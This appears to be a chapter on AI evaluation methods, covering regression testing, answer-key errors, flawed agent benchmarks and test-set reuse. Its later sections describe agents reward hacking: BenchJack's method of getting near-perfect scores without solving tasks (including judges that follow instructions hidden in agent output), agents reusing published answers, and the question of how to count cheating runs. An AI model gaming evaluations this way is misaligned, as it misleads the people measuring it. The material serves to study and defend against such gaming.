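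Updating the judge model can also distort a retest. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answered a search query, then compared their grades with human grades. With the same instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement on one dataset from 55.8% to 35.6%. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5 raised agreement, but 5.7% of grades changed from right to wrong. (Yu and colleagues describe this as a percentage of the grades that were previously correct, but it matches their accuracy figures only as a percentage of all grades.) If developers update the tested model and the judge together, they can't tell which update changed the score. They can avoid this by using the same judge to grade the outputs of both versions of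 the tested model.

### Regression suites

A regression suite makes some of these comparisons routine. The clinic's suite starts with fifteen messages, and each later round adds the failures that nurses have confirmed. Developers also add ordinary cases that must keep working, so they will notice if a repair for relatives' messages breaks the handling of repeat prescriptions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, frozen set of important tasks and past failures, which developers run after a change to the model, its instructions or the documents it uses. They check the new output for specific faults, such as a new factual error or a leak of private data. It need not match the old output word for word.

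A test suite takes longer to run as it grows. *CASPER* (2026) describes a way to divide a suite into groups of related cases and first run the ones a change is most likely to have affected.

Requiring a perfect score is impractical for a large suite. If a suite has 200 cases and a good model fails each one 1% of the time by chance, it will pass them all in only about 13% of runs (0.99^200). Developers can instead repeat each failed case and limit how often it may fail, with a stricter limit for cases about heart attacks than for those about prescriptions.

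A failure on an old case is good evidence that a fault has returned, but a pass can mean much less. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a repair works generally, and otherwise it works only on messages very similar to the training data. A general repair would pass the suite 95% of the time. If the suite's messages were not in the training data, a narrow repair might pass 20% of the time, and a pass would raise the probability of a general repair to

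0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 83%

If the developers trained on the suite's messages, a narrow repair would also pass about 95% of the time. The probability would then stay at 50%, because both kinds of repair would pass equally often.

That is why the clinic kept its fifteen confirmed failures out of training and used other messages from relatives for the repair. This protection weakens with use. If developers try ten versions and keep the one that does best on the suite, they have started to fit the model to the suite, just as choosing a version by its test score starts to fit it to the test. Adding new variants of old failures helps, as does keeping some cases hidden from the developers. Even a suite that has never been used contains only faults that someone has already found.

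### Changes in hosted models

Many organisations use a model hosted by a provider, which can change the model without telling them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes that these organisations run their own tests and block any update that fails. In an exploratory trial across several model versions, tests aimed at particular risks found regressions that did not show in overall scores.

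In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. They attribute part of GPT-4's decline to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that it had lost mathematical ability.

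Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the comparison was between openly different model versions. It therefore showed that an update can change behaviour, but not that providers secretly alter a model while keeping its name.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months to look for unannounced changes. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely first words of a reply. These probabilities vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over consecutive 24-hour periods and counted only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year. Almost all involved open models, although users might expect a published version to stay the same. None involved the 19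 models that OpenAI hosted itself, but one involved its GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. No provider confirmed a change, though two replied but declined to give details.

In a later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched for inputs on which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model can then determine which word it picks. With a handful of such inputs per model, they checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was confirmed by the public change log of Together AI, a provider that had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger, newer one. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per model per year.

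Both methods detect that a model's output has changed, but not whether it has become worse. They are cheap enough to run constantly, and an organisation can use them to decide when to run its more expensive regression suite. The cause of a change may also lie outside the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's serving systems that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

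## Finding faulty questions, answer keys and scoring programs

When a model fails a test case, the test may be at fault. At the clinic, more than a third of the model's apparent failures were the nurses' labelling mistakes. Other nurses could find these mistakes by relabelling every message, but that would cost about as much as building a new test. Auditors usually narrow the search using models' answers, then ask people to check the suspicious cases.

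### Detecting wrong answers in the key

An early method, confident learning, compares each label with the probabilities a model assigns (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, *Confident Learning*, 2021). The clinic would divide its labelled messages into five parts and get predictions for each part from a model trained on the other four. It would then set a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the model gives that label on messages that carry it. Suppose the average is 0.70 for "urgent" and 0.90 for "can wait". A message labelled "can wait" is suspect if the model gives "urgent" a probability of at least 0.70. With a threshold of 0.90 for both labels, the clinic would miss many of these errors, because this model is rarely that confident that a message is urgent.

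In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten widely used test sets and had crowdworkers check the labels it flagged. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets, and at least 6% for the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the mislabelled images, smaller networks often did better than larger ones once the labels were corrected, apparently because the larger ones had learned to reproduce the labelling errors. The method's main weakness is that it can't flag an error the model has learned from the labels.

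Language models can answer most benchmark questions without training on the benchmark's own labels, so a simpler check is to inspect the questions they get wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using questions from fifteen older benchmarks and inspecting each one that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They corrected the answer key if it was the only fault, and removed questions that contradicted themselves, allowed several answers or lacked necessary information. One contradictory arithmetic problem began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty. The researchers call the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible.

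Researchers removed 193 of 750 questions from three reading tests. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they removed 26 and corrected one answer key. That is 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives a rate of 5%. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures were caused by faults in the test.

The cleaning also exposed real model failures that had been hidden among the errors. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, failed to identify what "it" was in a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink". When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Developers can easily overlook such weaknesses because they tend to stop using a benchmark once scores reach 90% or 95% and to blame the remaining errors on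 the answer key.

Item response theory, which exam designers developed for human students, also considers which models miss a question. Its two-parameter form gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability rises with ability. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance. The four-parameter form adds a floor c, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d, the probability that even an extremely able model matches the key:

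P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a sound question, d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, able models find the right answer and the key counts it as an error, so d can fall to 0. A weak model may still match the key by guessing, or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. With a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, the chances of matching the key are:

| | Weak model (θ = −1) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
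|---|---|---|
| Sound key (d = 1) | 34% | 91% |
| Wrong key (d = 0) | 22% | 3% |

Suppose two weak models match the key and three strong ones don't. The probability of this is about 0.34² × 0.09³, or 0.00008, on the upper curve. On the lower curve it is 0.22² × 0.97³, or 0.044, which is more than 500 times as high. A question that only strong models fail is therefore more suspicious than one that is hard for every model.

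In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied this comparison to seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions and 114 models. They fitted each question's curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, then ranked the questions by how much better the second curve fitted. Of the 200 top-ranked questions, 95% had a wrong key. Ranking the questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key gave 91.5%, so the signal comes mainly from the strong models and the formula adds a little.

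However, GPT-5.4 checked these results by combining several strong models' judgements of which answer keys were wrong, so the 95% measures agreement among strong models more than agreement with human experts. A low ceiling can also mean that a question is ambiguous or too hard for any current model.

Land and Bikel traced many of the errors to older datasets, from which later benchmarks had copied questions along with their mistakes. They also used the wrong keys to examine reward models, which are trained to score replies. One reward model matched 78% of the labels they had detected as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

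### Wrong keys that models match

All three methods look for disagreement between models and the answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the error goes unnoticed and the model gets credit. Reviewing only the questions that models miss can therefore inflate their scores.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 40 wrong keys. A model answers 864 of the 960 questions with sound keys correctly. On the other 40, it gives the right answer to 30 and the key's wrong answer to ten. Its true score is 894. Reviewers inspect all the questions it appears to miss and correct the 30 wrong keys among them:

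| | Questions | Points before review | Points after reviewing the misses | Points after reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key | 960 | 864 | 864 | 864 |
| Wrong key, model right | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong key, model gives the same answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 874 | 904 | 894 |

The model's score was 2 points too low before the review and 1 point too high afterwards. This kind of review can raise the score but never lower it.

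Reviewing only one model's apparent failures can also distort comparisons. Suppose a second model is equally accurate but matches ten different wrong keys. Before the review, both models score 87.4%. Reviewers then correct the wrong keys only for questions the first model appeared to fail. The second model gains points on 20 of the corrected questions and loses points on the ten whose wrong keys it had matched. It gets no credit for its right answers to the ten questions whose keys are still wrong. It now scores 88.4% and the first model 90.4%, although both are right on 89.4% of the questions.

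Reviewing every question that either model misses would fix all 40 keys in this example. That is the advantage of using several models, as Vendrow and colleagues did. They still describe their error counts as a lower bound, because all the models may give the same wrong answer as the key. This is quite likely when the models were trained on similar text, and the review would then miss the questions on which they all make the same mistake.

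Stricter rules for flagging exam questions miss more of the faulty ones. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews a study by Gérard and colleagues that flagged a clinical pharmacology question only if two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The reported rates correspond to finding six of 17 problematic questions and wrongly flagging five of 70 sound ones. Reviewers waste little time on false alarms under this rule, but almost two thirds of the problematic questions stay in the exam.

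Auditors can estimate how many errors remain by also checking a random sample of the questions that models appear to get right. In the example, ten of the 874 credited answers are wrong, or about 1.1%, so a sample of 100 would contain about one. If the reviewers find none in 100, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

### Error rates in widely used benchmarks

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) describes a human review of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and university subjects. The reviewers re-annotated 5,700 questions, without relying on models to choose them, to create MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. An average over all subjects gives little warning of this, and a developer who used the virology score to judge a medical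 model would have been measuring the quality of the answer key as much as the model's ability.

Error rates tend to be much higher on tests made of questions that models fail. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues kept questions that leading models got wrong. This filter removes sound questions that a model solves, but it keeps a question with a wrong key even if every model answers it correctly, because the correct answer is marked wrong.

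Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each problem, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times to show where their answers disagreed with the key. Internal experts then accepted only 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for those that looked fixable, and the experts certified 1,143 revised questions. The researchers released the other 689 separately as uncertain, with a note on the expertise needed to settle each one.

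Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose problem or answer had been wrong. Much of the apparent difficulty of those questions came from the errors. But model answers helped the reviewers decide which questions to change, so if the models and a reviewer shared a misconception, the review could have left a wrong answer key in place.

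Even problems written by professional mathematicians can contain many errors. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Two models' scores are comparable only if both models were tested on the same version.

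*Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) used three language models as judges to audit 15 sets of Arabic test questions, and removed the 5.3% of questions that all three flagged as flawed. One answer key gave the number of NATO members as 15, although there are now 32. A reference solution to an arithmetic problem miscounted the coins in the question.

Requiring all three judges to agree protects sound questions but misses more of the flawed ones. If each judge independently caught 80% of the flawed questions and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, all three would flag only 51% of the flawed questions (0.8³) and about one sound question in 8,000 (0.05³). Judges that share training data will make the same mistakes more often than this calculation assumes, so requiring agreement protects sound questions less in practice.

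A question can also be badly written even if its answer key is correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that teachers use, such as stating the question clearly and offering plausible wrong options. Every question it checked from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, broke at least two rules. It also found that 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, appeared on the internet.

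Across the benchmarks, ten models correctly answered an average of 75% of the questions with two or more writing flaws and 84% of the others. When Balepur and colleagues removed the badly written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random moved each model by only one place. But Moore and Diana point out that the badly written questions may also cover harder material, so the flaws may not account for the whole difference in accuracy. The models that detected the flaws agreed only moderately with human annotators, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

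### Errors that auditors add

A repair to a question can introduce a new fault, just as retraining can damage a model. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by language models to make MMLU harder, and the average score of the ten models fell from 79% to 63%. Balepur and colleagues used their own detection tool and found more than one correct answer in 22% of the new questions, compared with 10% in MMLU. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The answer key has "zero", but a language model added "does not change" as a wrong option. Some of the drop therefore comes from models that chose a correct answer the key doesn't accept.

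GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, shows a similar trade-off. The cleaning reduced the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

Balepur and colleagues also gave three language models a list of the flaws in questions from TruthfulQA and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a flaw that the original didn't have. Even a well-written replacement may not test the same content. In a trial that Moore and Diana describe, experts judged 17 of 20 revised economics questions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

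An audit's software can also be wrong, and its report may contain no sign of this. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined their own attempt to check five safety benchmarks on two small models. They edited the test questions and measured how the scores moved. A change of format shouldn't affect the score, while a change to the property being tested should affect it on some benchmarks. They found five kinds of fault:

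- **Edits that never reached the model.** On two benchmarks, one scoring program built its prompts from the original text, so every edited prompt was identical to the unedited one.
- **Answers the software couldn't read.** For one model, a program extracted a valid answer from only 44% of replies and counted the rest as wrong.
- **A scoring method that didn't follow the benchmark's rules.**
- **Incorrect uncertainty estimates.** The program treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated.
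- **A measure unsuited to the benchmark.** On a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the group in a question changes, but the measure treated this as a lack of sensitivity.

Several of these faults produce falsely reassuring results. If an edit never reaches the model, the score doesn't change, and the benchmark appears perfectly stable. The researchers introduced one such fault while repairing another. Their new scoring program requested only the most likely words from the model, and when the words it needed were missing from that list, it measured the effect of an edit as exactly zero. They noticed this only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual results.

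Li and colleagues could not confirm a conclusion about any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, because their own rules required six checks and two had only been proposed. The study shows that such faults occur, but not how common they are in other audits. Auditors can test their software by planting known errors. For example, the clinic could secretly change 20 correct labels and count how many its method finds, though this would test the method only on the kinds of error the clinic thought to plant.

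### Flawed tasks and flawed scoring

A test for agents has more parts that can fail. Suppose the clinic tests an agent that books appointments. If the test calendar has no free slots, no agent can complete a booking, so the task is flawed and needs a new calendar. If the agent books the right slot but the scoring program fails it because of the wording of the confirmation, only the scoring is flawed, and the test needs a new scoring program.

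In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) base their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed exactly when it has the ability under test. It has outcome validity if a positive result means that the agent really succeeded. They found task validity flaws in seven of ten popular benchmarks, and outcome validity flaws also in seven.

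The airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, include requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged booking, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, outperforming an agent based on GPT-4o. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, the scoring program tried too few kinds of input and overestimated the share of correct code by 31 percentage points. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security test, they reduced its overestimate by 33 points.

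Developers can find many such faults with two trials that take little effort. The first is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task that requires an action. If it passes any of them, the scores are too high. The second is to submit a known correct solution. If that fails, either the task is impossible or the scoring program rejects good work.

Runs recorded as failures also need checking. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that scoring programs had marked as failures, from five benchmarks in which agents use a browser or desktop. Two language models reviewed the screenshots and actions of every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

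The agents had really failed in 122 of the 150 runs reviewed. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the scoring program rejected the result. In seven (4.7%), the task was impossible, and the evidence for the other five was unclear. On WebArena, the scoring program failed an agent that had correctly listed five recommended books. On OSWorld, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts on WorkArena, but with only 24 runs, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

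These examples fit into two kinds of fault and two directions of error:

| | Score too low | Score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed task | OSWorld asked for a battery level that didn't exist | On τ-bench, an agent passed by doing nothing |
| Flawed scoring | WebArena rejected a correct list of books | KernelBench accepted incorrect code |

If an agent passed 400 of 1,000 tasks and the same error rates applied to its 600 failures, about 64 of those failures would really be successes and 28 would be impossible tasks. Counting the 64 as passes and excluding the 28 would give a corrected score of 464 out of 972, or about 48% instead of 40%. But Dong and colleagues checked no recorded successes, so this correction can only raise the score. Failures wrongly recorded as successes could offset some or all of the gain.

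### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2024. An agent receives a report of a bug in a real program and writes a fix, and the scoring program runs tests on the fixed program. Although people had vetted these tests, some incorrect fixes passed and some correct ones failed.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

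The audited share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote a correct repair for every task could therefore lose many points, while one that had memorised the original programmers' repairs would lose none, because those repairs pass the tests. Near the top of the ranking, a higher score could reflect more memorisation of the published code instead of better programming.

Agents also passed some tasks without a correct repair. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in 5.2% of the tasks and found that 24% of the top 50 places in the ranking were wrong. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks from those that models failed, so its review was unlikely to find many such passes.

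### High scores without solved tasks

An agent may get a high score by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a program that searches benchmarks for ways to do this. BenchJack directs an AI coding agent to first map how the benchmark runs and scores a task, then look for known kinds of flaw, and finally try to get the highest score without doing any of the intended work. The agent must start the benchmark normally and may use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

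The search covers eight classes of flaw:

- poor separation between the agent and the evaluation
- answers shipped with the test
- an evaluation program that executes material from the agent
- a judge model that follows instructions hidden in the agent's output
- weak text matching
- gaps in the evaluation's logic
- trust in results that the agent can influence
- excessive permissions

The program identified 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and OSWorld. It obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage. A single fault in how a benchmark separates the agent from the evaluation can invalidate every score.

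Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, so a retest limited to those exploits would have suggested that the repairs had succeeded. But BenchJack found new exploits when it searched again, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. These four already separated the agent from the evaluation well, or had other sound design features. In the others, the agent could still influence its own evaluation, and small code changes couldn't prevent this.

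The researchers repeated the search and repair on the four better benchmarks. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no more exploits in those two, but a different tool might.

These results show what an agent could do, but not how often agents do it in ordinary tests. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for evidence in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. When a run looks suspicious, they ask separately whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the score is misleading as a result. If an agent opens a file containing the answers but submits its own work, the benchmark has exposed a shortcut and the agent may have tried to use it, but the score can still be valid.

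The researchers measure the effect as

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

An agent that scores 1.0 with a shortcut and 0.3 without it has a gap of 0.7. In the comparisons that were possible, the gap ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Evidence of exposure and reward hacking appeared in 67.0% of the runs on one science benchmark and in 66.7% of the tasks on AutoLab, a test of automated research. In one AutoLab task, the agent was supposed to discover an efficient way of sorting, but it reproduced a published solution and received full credit.

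This is a broad definition of hacking, since the agent may not have broken any rules, but the score is still misleading if the test was meant to measure discovery. A language model made the initial judgements, and a program then checked that each judgement cited real records of what the agent did, submitted and received credit for. These checks can catch invented evidence, but not every mistaken interpretation.

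### Runs in which a model cheats

After testers find cheating, they must decide how to count it. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gave three horizons for the model, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

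A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people about four hours. It solves 50 honestly, cheats successfully on 20 and fails 30:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as success | 70 of 100, or 70% | more than four hours |
| Leave those runs out | 50 of 80, or 62.5% | more than four hours |
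| Count it as failure | 50 of 100, or 50% | about four hours |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but models may cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve.

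Testers can avoid some of this guesswork by closing the shortcut and running the affected tasks again. If they can't, they should publish the number of runs that used the shortcut and the result under each counting rule. Otherwise a model that cheats more often can appear to have improved or worsened only because two teams counted the same behaviour differently.

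## Replacing worn-out test questions and keeping scores comparable

A test with sound questions, a correct answer key and a reliable scoring program still becomes less useful over time because of contamination, saturation and developers repeatedly choosing models by their scores on it. Organisers can replace the questions, but 70% on the new version may mean something quite different from 70% on the old one.

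### Fitting a test by chance

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, gives participants test cases without the labels, and they submit predicted labels. A public leaderboard shows each team's best score on one part of the hidden labels, and the final ranking uses the rest. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team could climb the public leaderboard without a model.

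Suppose the clinic ran such a competition with a public leaderboard scored on 4,000 messages. A team submits 1,000 lists of random labels. By chance, about half of the lists score above 50%, with an average score of about 50.6%. The team keeps these lists and takes a majority vote on each message. Voting combines their small advantages, so the resulting list scores about 61% on the public leaderboard. It would still score 50% on any other messages. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the false gain grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n).

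Developers can do much the same thing without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Their program looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out cases, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new cases. Because the program had used the held-out cases to choose the features, they could no longer serve as an independent check.

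### The Ladder

Both examples depend on frequent, precise feedback. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, gives a team a new score only when its latest submission clearly beats its previous best:

1. Choose a step size η, and set the team's best reported error R to infinity.
2. Calculate the error of the new submission on the hidden labels.
3. If this error is below R − η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make it the new R.
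4. Report R, whether or not it has changed.

Suppose η is one percentage point. A first submission with an error of 20.3% gets a reported error of 20%. A second with 19.4% isn't more than one point below the reported 20%, so the team sees 20% again. A third with 18.8% is, so the team sees 19%.

The team learns almost nothing from a submission that fails to improve, and with steps of one point it can improve only about a hundred times. This limits the number of different sequences of replies it could ever receive, and therefore the number of models it could build in response to them. Blum and Hardt count these sequences and show that the hidden labels probably give an accurate score for every model in all of them. With high probability, the difference between the reported error and the true error of the best submission so far is at most

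O((log(kn) / n)^(1/3))

The guarantee now depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions. It covers the best submission but not the others, which is enough for a leaderboard.

But the guarantee is very loose for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the full formula guarantees at 95% confidence only that the reported error is within about 22 points of the true error, even with the best choice of η. That is twice the false gain from the random lists. Guaranteeing a margin of five points would take about 350,000 labels.

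The algorithm does much better in practice than this worst case. Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no step size. It requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences in error between the new submission and the previous best. If two models disagree about correctness on 10% of 4,000 messages, the new one must gain about half a point. This version has no proof, but it showed only a small bias when the researchers attacked it with random lists. Few of the lists set a new best, because each one that does makes it less likely that the next will.

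The researchers also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. Because the original competition had shown little sign of overfitting, this result shows that the method does little harm to a ranking that is already accurate. It doesn't show how much the method would improve a ranking distorted by overfitting.

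### The reusable holdout

A developer who is still building a model needs more feedback than a leaderboard gives. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, sits between the developer and the held-out set. The developer can ask for any average, such as a model's accuracy or the correlation of one feature with the label:

1. Choose a threshold T and a budget B, and add a little random noise to the threshold.
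2. For each request, calculate the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than the noisy threshold, plus some fresh noise, return the training figure.
4. If they differ by more, return the held-out figure with a little noise added. Then take one from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

When the threshold T is four points, a developer whose model scores 70% on the training set and 69% on the held-out set gets the answer 70%. If the held-out score is 55%, the answer is about 55% and the budget falls by one. The noise limits how much any single held-out case can influence the answers, which is a property called differential privacy. This prevents the developer from gradually fitting a model to those cases.

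Let m be the number of requests, τ the largest error the developer will accept and β the chance of exceeding it. The guarantee holds until the budget runs out if the number of held-out cases is at least

C × (ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

where C is a constant. Since m appears only inside logarithms, ten times as many requests need only slightly more data. The budget matters much more, because only a request that exposes overfitting reveals a held-out figure.

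When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the false accuracy disappeared. In a second simulation they gave 20 of the features a weak but real link to the label, and the program still found a useful classifier. These runs are evidence that the method works in practice, but they used smaller thresholds than the proof requires, so its guarantee does not cover them.

Both algorithms work only if someone controls access to the answers. They can't protect a benchmark that anyone can download.

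### Rebuilding two famous tests

By 2019, researchers had been choosing image classifiers by their scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new tests for both to see how much of the progress was real. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they used photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet test had 10,000.

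Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than the chance error of about one point. If repeated selection had caused this, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the longest history of scores to learn from. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the newer ones lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the results fit the line

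new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues suspected that their images were slightly harder. Workers had looked at sets of candidate images and selected those that showed a given object, and the share who selected an image indicates how clear it is. The researchers used this share to assemble three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs:

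| Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change from the original accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by 14 points. Even so, the first version should have been about as easy as the original test, because workers had selected the original's images only 71% of the time on average.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained most of this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). With only about ten workers per image, some unclear images get a high share by luck, so a test that includes them is harder than its average share suggests. After correcting for this, they estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

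Reuse was therefore probably not the main cause of the drop. Recht and colleagues can't rule out an effect that lowered every model's score by the same amount. They suggest that researchers may have followed something like the Ladder without knowing it, by paying attention only to clear improvements.

### Leaked questions and private trials

The result for image classifiers may not hold for language models. Those classifiers were mostly trained on a fixed training set, whereas language models may have been trained on the test questions.

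In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of such contamination by testing models on GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but leading models showed little difference. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions. As with ImageNet, a small gap could also come from the new questions being slightly harder, but that would have affected the leading models too.

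Selection can also inflate scores on leaderboards whose questions never repeat. On Chatbot Arena, people ask their own question, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good versions each had a rating with a random error of ten points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

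The site's operators disputed several of the figures and replied that they publish a score only for the version a company releases. This policy addresses the effect of luck if the published rating is based on votes cast after the company chose that version, because a version that was lucky in the earlier votes is no more likely to be lucky in the new ones. A company that runs 27 trials may still learn more about what voters like than a company that runs one.

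### Sources of new questions

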